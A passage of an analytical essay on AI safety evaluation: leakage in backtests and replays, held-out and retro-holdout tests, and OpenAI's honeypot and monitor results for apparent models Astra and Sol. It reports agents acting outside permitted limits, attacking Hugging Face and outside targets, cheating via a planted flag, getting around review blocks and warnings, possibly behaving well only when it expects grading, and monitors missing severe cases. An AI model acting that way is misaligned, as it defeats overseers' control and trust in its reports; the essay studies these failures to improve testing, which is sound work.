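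A similar effect could occur in a safety replay. If a company replays only runs that ended in an incident, a monitor whose instructions mention this, or a model that infers it, could treat each run as suspect from the first step. Mixing in ordinary runs from the same weeks would remove that clue.

Search engines can also leak later information, even when results are restricted by date, because websites update old pages without changing the date and may show today's headlines beside a five-year-old article. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited date-restricted searches on Google and DuckDuckGo, using nearly 400 forecasting questions on each. At least one retrieved page revealed major later information for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one gave the answer itself for 41% and 55%, respectively. The Brier score, the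 average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.24 with leak-free documents and 0.10 with documents that strongly suggested or stated the answer. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the leak made a forecaster that barely beat this baseline look good.

Search results can leak later information even after every page containing it has been removed. Paleka and colleagues found that a search for "wuhan", restricted to the time before the pandemic, gave prominence to the city's virology institute. Even if every page in such a list is old, the search engine ranks them using what people have learned since. Filtering can also bias a test. If a publisher later updated an article that originally pointed towards the wrong answer, the filter removes misleading evidence that a forecaster would have had to deal with at the time.

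Evaluators can at least measure how much their filter misses. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for backtesting forecasters, randomly sampled 10,000 search results that remained after filtering and had a language model check them for facts dated after the cutoff. The model flagged 137, or 1.37%. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results the model had not flagged. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged results could contain leaks, which would raise the total to about 1.7%.

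That is a good audit, but a low leak rate per result can mean a high rate per question. If a model reads 50 results for each question and the leaks are spread independently, half of the questions will include at least one leak. Evaluators should report the share of questions affected, as should developers who use search or read-only services in a replay.

The model's own training data can leak too, and this is harder to measure. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show that comparing a model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff is an unreliable way to detect this leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions resolved after each model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorised any answer. Four of the five still did better on the questions that resolved earlier, a difference that would usually be taken as a sign of leakage.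 This is probably because models legitimately know more about the months just after their cutoff than about later ones.

They also prove that no amount of data from the backtest alone can separate this effect from leakage. One solution is to add a control model whose training ended before all the events. Suppose the tested model's average error rises from 0.12 on events before its cutoff to 0.20 on events after it, while the control's error on the same events rises from 0.17 to 0.20. The control can't have memorised any of these events, so its rise of 0.03 estimates the effect of time, and the remaining 0.05 of the tested model's rise estimates the leakage. This works only if both models' knowledge becomes outdated at the same rate. If the control were too weak to show any effect of time, a model with no leakage would look contaminated.

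Even a partial memory of the outcome can greatly reduce a forecast's error. Zhang and Stadie model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way from its value without the leak to the true outcome, which reduces the squared error by a share w(2 − w). If a model would have given an event a 60% chance without the leak and the event occurred, its squared error would be 0.16. A leak with w = 0.5 moves the forecast to 80% and cuts the error to 0.04, a 75% reduction.

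The aids that make an agent replay realistic can also leak information from after the point where the replay begins. Read-only access to network services shows their current state, which may include permissions that the company tightened after the incident. The record of the original run includes later events, and the simulator could reveal some of them too early. The model under test may also have been trained on published accounts of the incident.

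A detail from the wrong date can affect behaviour without revealing an answer. In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the environment contained a newer version of the program in which the bug no longer occurred. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and searched for the fix. In a safety replay, the model could infer from a detail like this that it is in a test.

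Cutting off the internet to prevent leaks also removes the opportunity to misbehave if the agent's original misbehaviour involved the internet. It is a reasonable restriction when a test measures whether a model can repair a bug. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* recommends frozen, time-stamped copies of web pages, which preserve some access without letting in later information. A developer has to save these copies at the time of the original run, so it must decide what to keep before it knows which runs it will want to replay.

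### OpenAI's replay of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI described a replay that helped it decide whether to restore employees' access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. It had paused access after the model repeatedly acted outside its permitted limits. OpenAI then trained the model further and built a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. It replayed "a small set" of the internal environments where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on, and afterwards restored limited access.

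OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all judged low-severity. It gives no counts, so the safeguards could have caught four of ten misaligned actions instead of one, or 58 of 60 instead of 20. It also doesn't say how often the safeguards interrupted harmless work in the test. It does describe the first version as deliberately conservative and says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

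The company warns in a footnote that the agent may not repeat its bad action, because of randomness and an imperfect reconstruction. This makes the missing counts more important. If the company replayed ten environments and the model misbehaved in only four of them, the safeguards were tested on only four cases. The usual remedy is to run each replay several times. If the model repeats a bad action in 30% of runs, ten runs from the same starting point have a 97% chance of producing it at least once. But more runs won't help if the rebuilt environment lacks whatever provoked the action.

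Even perfect results from a small set would leave the miss rate very uncertain. If the safeguards faced 10 independent serious actions and caught every one, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate would still be 26%. With 20 such actions, the limit would be 14%. Several runs from one environment aren't independent, so the number of environments matters as well as the number of runs.

The severity judgments also need explaining, because OpenAI doesn't say who the reviewers were or what standard they used. In one of the missed cases it describes, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. If the reviewers called this low-severity because nothing happened, the rating partly reflects luck. The rating may be fair if they considered what the command would have done and still thought the harm would be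 small.

Incidents like the replayed ones had shaped the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say that it set any incidents aside for the replay, so the safeguards' designers had probably already studied the failures tested in the replay.

An earlier OpenAI experiment, reported in the GPT-5.5 system card, suggests how large the difference might be for unfamiliar failures. OpenAI ran a monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that people had labelled as severity 3, and it rated them 3 or higher in 97.6% of runs. The company then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and tested it on examples of that kind. The monitor still rated 95% of the severe cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have been unlikely to see most of the severe cases rated lower, although the company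 was developing ways to show them unusual lower-rated cases. The July replay used a different monitor, but the same experiment could be run on it.

The July replay therefore supports only the claim that the new safeguards responded to some known failures better than the old ones did, and it doesn't give a catch rate. OpenAI also says it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access. This is some evidence, since it comes from real use, but the company would learn of many such cases only through the monitoring it was testing.

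One critic objected that OpenAI had never properly set out the standard it used when it decided to restore access. The critic had looked through several companies' safety frameworks and found many definitions of the capability level at which a company must act, but no solid test of when it may resume. The typical wording was "reduced to an acceptable level". The critic wanted companies to publish their criteria before making such decisions. This seems right, and OpenAI could easily have done it for the replay. For example, it could have announced that it would restore access only if the safeguards caught all of at least 30 serious actions from at least ten environments, a third of them unknown to the designers.

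The critic also pointed out that deployment safeguards were deliberately off during a separate security evaluation in July, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This doesn't show that the replay was wrong, but a replay with safeguards on isn't evidence about work done without them. The company therefore also needs to say where the safeguards will be active.

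### What can be restored

The table sets out what a developer can restore and what it can still claim after using a substitute.

| Component | Can the developer restore it? | Usual substitute | How to test the substitute | Claim that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes, if it kept the weights and sampling settings | The candidate model or a retrained version | Replay the original model on its own traffic | How the substitute behaves in these situations |
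| Instructions | Yes, if it saved dated copies | The current system prompt | Run the old and new prompts on the same prefixes | Behaviour under the prompt used in the replay |
| Tools | Partly, since it can keep old software but not outside services | A tool simulator | Hide recorded responses and see whether the simulator reproduces them; use a judge that played no part in tuning | Differences between models that used the same simulator |
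| External state | Often for files, rarely for other people's systems | A time-matched copy or frozen web pages | Compare the copy with the original record and search it for later information | Behaviour on tasks whose state was saved |
| Date | It can set back the clock, but not the model's knowledge | Date filters and models with an earlier training cutoff | Audit a sample of retrieved material; compare with a clean control model | Results with a stated leakage rate |
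| User | No | Recorded messages or a simulated user | Compare simulated replies with real users' replies to the same answers | Behaviour up to the next user message; beyond that, behaviour with a simulated user |
| Safeguards | Yes, if it saved the settings | The new safeguards | Run old and new safeguards on the same incidents, on harmless work and on incidents kept from the designers | Better handling of known failures, and of new ones only if some incidents were held out |

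## Held-out tests and the gap between seen and unseen data

A developer who didn't hold back any data at the start can still check for overfitting by writing a second test of the same kind and comparing the scores. But the new items may be harder, so a lower score on them is weak evidence of overfitting until someone has ruled out a difference in difficulty.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the best-known tests in machine learning. In both, a model has to name the object in a picture, and researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost ten years. The team collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and labelling instructions.

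The models did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, which is about as much as the field had gained in five years. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the gap into three parts. If L is a model's error rate, S and S′ are the old and new tests, and D and D′ are the populations of images behind them, then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

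The first bracket measures overfitting, since it compares the old test images with other images from the same population. The second measures the difference in difficulty between the two populations. The third measures chance variation from drawing the new test images, which is only about one point either way with 10,000 images.

One model's drop in accuracy can't show whether it overfit the old test or the new test is harder, but the two causes produce different patterns across many models. The newest models lost the least accuracy, whereas overfitting should have made them lose the most, because they come from the most years of tuning on the old test. On CIFAR-10, an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

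That points to harder images, as does a further experiment. At least ten paid workers had looked at each candidate image for the new ImageNet test and selected it if they thought it showed the right object. Recht and colleagues used these selections to build three versions of the test, all with correctly labelled images from the same source.

| Images chosen | Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
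|---|---|---|
| To match the original test's selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a selection rate of 70% or more | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Those with the highest selection rates | 93% | +2.1 points |

A cleaning rule that most papers would describe in one line moved the average score by 14 points.

Recht and colleagues also sketch a simple model of how harder images could lower every score without changing the ranking. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount δ and vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, a classifier with accuracy a on the old test should have accuracy Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − δ) on the new one, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With δ = 0.34 for both models, the formula predicts 72.9% for the top ImageNet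 model and 43.0% for AlexNet, a much older model that scored 26 points lower on the old test. These predictions are close to the measured accuracies of 72.2% and 44.0%.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern would look much the same if reusing the old test had inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

The same thing could easily happen in safety testing. Suppose a team builds its first refusal test from prompts that all five reviewers called harmful, and its second from prompts that at least three called harmful. A model will probably refuse fewer prompts in the second test even if it has never seen either. To interpret the drop, readers need the selection rule for both tests and the scores of several other models on both.

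### When do two tests match?

A language model's training data may contain the test itself, a problem that image classifiers mostly lacked. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues published GSM1k, a new set of school arithmetic problems modelled on the public set GSM8k. Accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems, and it tended to fall more for models that showed more signs of having memorised the old ones. Harder problems alone wouldn't explain that correlation, but the two sets may not have been equivalent.

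Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, reached that conclusion about GSM1k after developing a stricter procedure. They call their kind of test a retro-holdout, a held-out set that researchers build after the original test is already public. They built one for part of TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. People wrote all the new questions, without help from a language model. The team would accept the new set only if four checks found no significant difference from the old one at the 5% level:

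1. Models from before TruthfulQA's release answer both sets. They can't have seen either, so they should do equally well on both.
2. A small language model learns to label questions as old or new, and then labels questions that it hasn't seen. It was right 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
3. People see two old questions and one new one, and try to pick out the new one. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, slightly below the 33.3% expected from guessing.
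4. A program measures how similar the questions within each set are to one another, and compares the result with random divisions of all the questions.

The team then tested 20 more recent models. Some scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B, an openly released model. An earlier study had hidden one of the wrong answers in each original TruthfulQA question and asked the same three models to fill it in. GPT-3.5 reproduced the hidden answer exactly in 10% of cases, GPT-4 in 12% and Mistral 7B in 15%, so Mistral 7B showed the clearest signs of memorisation but had the smallest gap. Three models are too few to show a trend, but this suggests that checking for memorised text is a poor substitute for testing on new questions.

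These checks are much better than asserting that two tests are alike, but a check may find no significant difference just because it has too little data, so smaller studies are more likely to pass. For two of the three older models, the difference in difficulty had a margin of error of 7 to 8 points. The most precise result was 1.3 points, plus or minus 2.8, so the new questions could be about 4 points harder for that model. If they were also about 4 points harder for GPT-4, about 7 points of its 11-point gap would remain unexplained. A stricter rule would require the whole range covered by the margin of error to fall within a stated limit, say 3 points, and this result would narrowly fail it.

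The older models were also weak, so their scores might not reveal a difference in difficulty that affects only more capable models. Haimes and colleagues had to give the older models examples and extra attempts to get useful scores. The procedure for building a retro-holdout also allows several rounds of revision, using tools that show which words distinguish the new questions from the originals. Revision makes the two sets more alike, but it also fits the new set to the checks. A final round of checks with new participants and a different classifier would show how much of the similarity remains when the new set has not been fitted to the checks.

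Haimes and colleagues conclude that developers will game evaluations if nobody oversees them. Their results don't show intent, because a public test can get into training data through ordinary copies on the web. The score is too high either way, so the cause matters little to someone relying on it.

### Practice prompts and official prompts

Holding some data back at the start is much easier than building a matching test afterwards. Haimes and colleagues suggest that test makers keep part of each test private, regularly compare models' scores on the public and private parts, and retire the test once the gap becomes significant.

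AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has public prompts for practice and hidden prompts for the official test. A developer can use the practice prompts to find its model's weaknesses, and overfitting to those prompts should not raise the official score. If both sets are drawn at random from one pool, the gap between the model's scores on them is a fairly clean measure of overfitting, because one set should be harder than the other only by chance.

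A held-out test can detect a gap between seen and unseen prompts only if the gap is large relative to the sampling error. If each set has 1,000 independent prompts and the model answers about 5% of them unsafely, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 1 percentage point. The test would probably miss a rise from 5% to 6%, even though that is a 20% increase in unsafe answers.

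An evaluator who sends hidden prompts to the developer's own servers also has to trust the developer not to read them in its logs. The encrypted Google pilot was meant to solve this problem. Even without reading the prompts, a developer can overfit to the hidden set if it submits many versions of its model and sees an official score for each, as in the earlier leaderboard examples.

### Vulnerabilities newer than the model

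OpenAI used a temporal holdout, with test items newer than the model's training data, when it assessed whether GPT-6 Astra could carry out cyberattacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company was concerned about contamination and built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

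Scores on the newer vulnerabilities were far lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model's release, gives these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, older vulnerabilities | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

One of the older tasks provides some direct evidence of contamination. Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, recalled a different one from its training, and broke in through that. OpenAI says in the system card that scores on older vulnerabilities may be inflated for this reason.

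But contamination may not explain the whole 61-point drop. The newer vulnerabilities could be harder to exploit, as the newer ImageNet pictures were harder to classify. The two tests may also count success differently. OpenAI describes the original test as measuring progress through increasingly powerful attacks, up to running any code the attacker wants, but it describes results on the new test as rates of running such code. If the original test gave partial credit and the new one did not, scores would drop even without contamination.

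The new test is also small, so its results are imprecise. If Astra could either always or never exploit each vulnerability, the standard error of its 39.0% would be about 11 points. In a report for Fortune, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) found that OpenAI changed Sol's score on this test from 5.5% to 11.5% on launch day. The company later told her it was looking into changing it back, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. The change reduces Astra's 39.0% from about seven times Sol's score to just over three times. A later appendix to the system card gives Astra's score as 31.5%.

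The new test was still worth building because it shows a much larger difference between Astra and Sol and leaves room to measure the next model. On the old test, Astra had reached the maximum score and seemed only about a quarter better than Sol.

Contamination has opposite effects on tests of danger and tests of good behaviour. A model that has memorised old attacks may seem more dangerous than it is, and the developer may then add more safeguards than necessary. A model that has memorised which requests to refuse may seem safer than it is.

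### Attackers that the model hasn't met

Tests of refusals often use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. For Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks about biological, violent and cyber harm, written by other AI models instructed to break past GPT models. Half the prompts in each evaluation came from a held-out attacker, one that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

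Testing a model against an unseen attacker is a stronger test than using new prompts from a familiar one. A model could learn that a certain attacker often wraps its requests in fictional court documents, and refuse anything that looks like one. New prompts from that attacker wouldn't reveal this, but prompts from an attacker with other habits might.

To see the benefit, readers need separate scores for the two halves. A model that refuses 95% of the prompts overall might have refused all of the familiar attacker's prompts and only 90% of the other's. Readers also need to know how different the attackers are, since two attackers built from the same model might write very similar prompts. A developer could measure this by training the classifier from the retro-holdout work to tell the two attackers' prompts apart. Here, the developer should want the classifier to succeed, because that would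 show that the prompts differ.

Fixed jailbreak tests are much worse for comparing an old model with a new one. Suppose two models each independently fail on 20% of an attacker's prompts. If the developer keeps only the prompts that the older model failed on, that model fails all of them when retested. The newer model still fails only 20%, so it looks five times as robust even though it is no better. OpenAI acknowledges this effect and writes that the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected because the attackers had targeted earlier models.

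Haimes and colleagues ran into a similar problem. TruthfulQA had filtered many of its questions by discarding those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. A matching set would have needed the same filter, but that model is no longer available, so the team could only reproduce the unfiltered questions. A developer that builds a test by attacking a model should therefore keep a copy of the model so that others can build an equally hard test later.

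OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. The company describes these attackers as held out and "quite different" from those used in training. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. This is a hard standard, because a model that withstands 98% of independent attempts has only a 36% chance of withstanding 50 in a row. Astra did better than earlier models, and the old-target problem affects this comparison less because each attack adapts to the model it targets.

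### The honeypot test

OpenAI's best-known evidence for Astra's alignment comes from a test based on the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents in that attack had been working on ExploitGym, a set of security exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. For the test, OpenAI took some of the hardest exercises and planted a second copy of the flag somewhere the model wasn't supposed to go, such as an internal server for software packages. Breaking into that server was about as hard as solving an easy exercise. This gave a model that kept failing at its real task a tempting way to cheat, so OpenAI calls the test a honeypot.

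At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned exercise legitimately in 1.3% of runs. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

OpenAI has published several figures for Sol on this test: 56% on September 1, 48% in the launch announcement two days later, and 55.4% in the system card. On September 22 it added results from an updated version of the test, in which Sol attempted the attack in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53.0%. Different levels of reasoning effort or different definitions of an attack could explain the variation. All of these figures are far above Astra's zero, but a spread of more than 11 points would matter a great deal if the two models were closer.

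The zero is much more impressive if Astra learned a general rule about staying within its task and applied it to a new situation than if its training included something very similar. The first edition of the system card did not make clear which was the case, and OpenAI revised the alignment section on September 9, six days after release.

### What OpenAI clarified

OpenAI's assurances in the revised card differ from test to test. OpenAI says it built two of the tests after Astra had finished training. In one, a second model has just blocked the agent's action as unsafe (OpenAI calls this Auto-review), and the test measures whether the agent tries to get around the block. In the other, the agent meets a warning or an access restriction in its working environment.

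OpenAI says only that it developed the honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident. That is a weaker statement, because Astra was still in training then and the test could have existed before that training ended. *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the incident, strengthened its alignment training, and then continued with smaller-scale work.

The company also says it built no honeypot training environments to target this test or reproduce the incident. Its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and it presents the honeypot as a check on whether that lesson carries over. If so, the honeypot tested Astra on a rule it had been trained to follow, in a situation it had not seen. That is a reasonable thing to test, and probably the most one can ask of a company whose agents have just attacked someone.

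OpenAI also added warnings that the honeypot covers two planted services in unusually hard security exercises, and that a rate of zero there doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, says that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", and the revised card keeps this main claim. A new sentence in the card refers readers to the alignment section for how the tests relate to training and how evaluation awareness limits the results.

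### The critics and the reply

Several AI safety researchers and commentators doubted that the honeypot result showed much about alignment. Some objected that OpenAI might be fixing particular misbehaviours without changing their causes. They noted that Astra's rates had fallen to zero in tests resembling the July incident, but by less in tests resembling ordinary work. The system card's figures fit this description fairly well.

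| Test | How it relates to training or to the incident | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the honeypot | Based on the incident | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Obeying improper instructions on a message board | Draws on the incident; OpenAI revised it repeatedly to provoke the behaviour | 52% | 0% | 100% |
| Getting around an Auto-review block | Built after training | 5% | 0% | 100% |
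| Getting around a warning | Built after training | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Causing harm in simulated office work | OpenAI trains Astra to take care in such work | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Severe flags in replayed coding tasks | Past tasks from OpenAI's staff | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |

The pattern could also arise if the model had learned a sound general rule but applied it perfectly in clear cases and less well in doubtful ones. Breaking into a server is plainly forbidden, while a warning in an office program may leave doubt about what the user would want. The Auto-review result is some evidence for this explanation, because OpenAI built that test after training and Astra still scored zero, although Sol's rate was already low.

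The other main objection was that Astra may have recognised the honeypot. Transformer, an AI news site, reported the concern that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass OpenAI's tests. In about half of its honeypot runs, Astra's written reasoning included speculation about how someone might grade or monitor it. OpenAI writes that tests where this happens "can be treated similarly to contaminated evals". By that standard, a test may not count as properly unseen even if it was absent from the training data.

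But Sol attacked the honeypot in more than half of its runs, even though its reasoning considered grading or monitoring in nearly all of them, so recognising a test evidently doesn't stop a model from misbehaving. OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether the exercise was deliberately impossible, while Sol's also covered how the honeypot was built. The critics must therefore also assume that the risk of being caught deters Astra more than Sol, or that Astra judges that risk better. Astra's greater control over its written reasoning makes this harder to rule out.

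One critic went further and called the perfect score alarming. He argued that a fall of 50% to 75% would have been good news, but that a fall to zero where cheating would certainly be discovered suggests the model has learned when not to cheat. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because it would make a model that attacks the honeypot in one run out of five look better than one that never does. But he is right that a model's good behaviour when it would certainly be caught can't show what it would do when it probably wouldn't be.

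OpenAI's head of alignment replied that Astra's improvement came from general techniques the company had been developing long before the incident. He said the honeypot was a very recent addition and unlike anything in the model's reinforcement learning. He also cited better results in replays, deception tests and realistic computer work, and conceded that the system card should have explained all this. One critic answered that replays have the same weakness, because they don't distinguish a model that behaves well from one that misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it. He wanted OpenAI to publish more about its training methods and let outsiders review them.

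The reply is credible on the points it covers, but only OpenAI can check it. Results from other scenarios are more useful because they show whether the good behaviour carries over. The UK's AI Security Institute based the simulated test mentioned earlier on real cases of models attacking open-source software. Astra had to solve a hard security exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

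So Astra's restraint in the honeypot test didn't fully carry over to another test of the same kind of misconduct. Explicit instructions also made a difference, which suggests that the Auto-review result, where the model has just received an explicit refusal, is weak evidence of how the model treats unstated boundaries. The 12% and the zero aren't directly comparable, though, because Astra often suspected that the institute's test was a simulation.

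GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra that OpenAI added to the card on September 22, is a cleaner example. It also never attacked the honeypot, but in the message-board test it carried out the improper instructions in 11% of the runs where it found the board. Its perfect score on the honeypot test didn't predict a perfect score on the message-board test, even though OpenAI ran both tests and based them on the same incident.

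### How new is a new test?

These tests are all held out in some sense, but they ask a model to generalise over very different distances.

| What is new | Example | What it can expose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The items | Hidden AILuminate prompts | Memorised prompts | Other styles of attack |
| The attacker | OpenAI's held-out jailbreak attacker | Defences fitted to one attacker's habits | Misbehaviour that no attacker asked for |
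| The type of scenario | The institute's test with accidental internet access | Good behaviour learned only for familiar situations | Real users, tools and permissions |
| The deployment | A new group of customers using their own tools | Failures that depend on how people really use the model | The next deployment |

Passing a test lower in the table is generally stronger evidence, but one test can't replace another, because a model can do well in a new type of scenario and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak it has never seen.

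The sample size also depends on the developer's claim. Ten thousand prompts from one held-out attacker are a large sample for a claim about that attacker, but a sample of one for a claim about attackers in general. Suppose a model's failure rate averages 10% and varies between attackers with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With m attackers and n prompts from each, the standard error of the estimated average is √(5²/m + 900/(mn)) percentage points, where 900 is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result at that rate. One attacker with 10,000 prompts gives a standard error of 5.0 points. Ten attackers with 100 prompts each give 1.8 points, with a tenth as many prompts in total.

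The numbers are even less favourable for types of scenario. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of some broad class of scenarios would produce no attacks, a developer would need to see no attacks in 29 scenarios chosen at random from that class. The honeypot test is one scenario with two planted services, however many times OpenAI runs it. Developers could get more out of the scenarios they have by leaving out one type at a time, training on the rest and testing on the type they left out. Repeating the training would take a lot of compute for a full-size model but would be feasible for a monitor or a classifier.

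Real deployment is the hardest of these to test in advance. OpenAI says its replay of coding tasks is mainly evidence about internal use, because customers use the model differently. A company could treat each new group of customers as a held-out test by recording the failure rate it expects for that group before giving them access, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT.

Whether a case is unseen also depends on which system the developer is testing. OpenAI says that, based on retrospective testing, the safeguards its products had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Those safeguards already existed when the attack happened, so the attack is an unseen case for them, but not for the safeguards OpenAI built afterwards. The company gives no details of this test, so readers can't tell how closely it reproduced the attack.

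A test also becomes less novel over time. The honeypot's design is now public, including the planted server and the definition of cheating. These details may end up in later models' training data, and OpenAI's teams know which result they would like to see. OpenAI will need a new honeypot for the next model, and it should run Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on that one too. A sharp change in Sol's cheating rate would suggest that the two tests aren't equally tempting.

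## Finding selective choice of data, categories and measures

A developer can run an evaluation on data that no model or safeguard has seen and still mislead readers by choosing what to count and what to publish. This can happen without dishonesty, because most evaluations involve dozens of small decisions, and people easily find good reasons for the ones that make their product look safe, especially if they have already seen some results.

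### Choices that can favour a result

The examples in this table are invented.

| Choice | How it could flatter a model or safeguard |
|---|---|
| Time window | The company measures misbehaviour in the first week after release, before a new jailbreak spreads among users |
| Exclusions | It drops the answers that the grader refused to judge, which include some of the most harmful ones |
| Incidents | It tests a new monitor on incidents that the old monitor caught, so the kinds that the old one missed never enter the test |
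| Categories | It merges a category that got worse with a larger one that improved |
| Grader version | It rewords the grader's instructions after a surprisingly bad result and keeps the wording that gives a more plausible one |
| Success threshold | It counts an action as caught if the monitor gave any warning, although staff read only the most serious warnings |
| Baseline | It compares the new model with one from two years ago instead of the one that customers use now |
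| Model checkpoint | It takes the safety score from one checkpoint and the capability score from another |
| Stopping point | It keeps adding test runs until the improvement becomes significant, then stops |

The success threshold can matter more than any change to the safeguard. In OpenAI's experiment with unfamiliar misbehaviour, moving the threshold by one severity level was the difference between catching nearly all the severe cases and missing most of them.

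Deciding when to stop collecting data based on the results makes false positives more likely, even if the team publishes all the data it collected. Suppose a team tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result. If there is no real difference, it has about a 14% chance of finding one anyway.

The wording of the grader's instructions can also change a result substantially. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test. One grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged every answer under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and the share for Sonnet's own answers ranged from 4.8% to 21.9%. Sonnet looked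 safer than GLM-5 under one version (5.8% against 7.9%) and less safe under another (16.8% against 15.0%).

The effect was much smaller for some kinds of harm. Rates moved by almost 40 points for copyright requests, but only about 3 to 5 points for cybercrime, misinformation, illegal activity, and chemical and biological weapons. Zhang had no human labels to compare the verdicts with, so the study can't show which of the 12 wordings is most accurate, and a developer could have defended any of them.

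### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective publication in AI concerns user preferences, but safety results can be selected in the same way. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies privately tested many unreleased variants there and published only the score of the variant they released. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard.

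To see how much this could help, they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They also entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this. It points out that the error bars for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. It also rejects a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by 100 points, because the gain's size depended on a variance the researchers had chosen. That objection is fair. The paper is also inconsistent about the gain, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another.

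But private testing is a problem because of this noise. If the published error bars are 95% intervals, each copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 22 points too high on average, by the best-of-k calculation given earlier. LMArena's own estimate, a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, is probably lower because more votes reduce the noise.

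LMArena also says the bias disappears as new users vote on the released model. This is right in principle, because new votes are fresh test data, but if the published score is a simple average of old and new votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones only reduces an 11-point bias to about 7. Publishing a score from the new votes alone would remove the bias. LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes, but only if its developer tested more than ten variants in parallel. Testing ten identical variants already produces about three-quarters of the bias from testing 27.

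In an earlier reply, the leaderboard's operators had stressed that they publish only the score of the model that a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the reply didn't address selection. The company can use the private scores to decide which model to release, so the rule doesn't prevent cherry-picking.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. We can't tell from either side's estimate how much Meta gained, because the scores of its other variants aren't public. A fixed safety test is more vulnerable than the Arena in one respect, because no new votes come in to gradually correct the published score.

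### Trading algorithms and clinical trials

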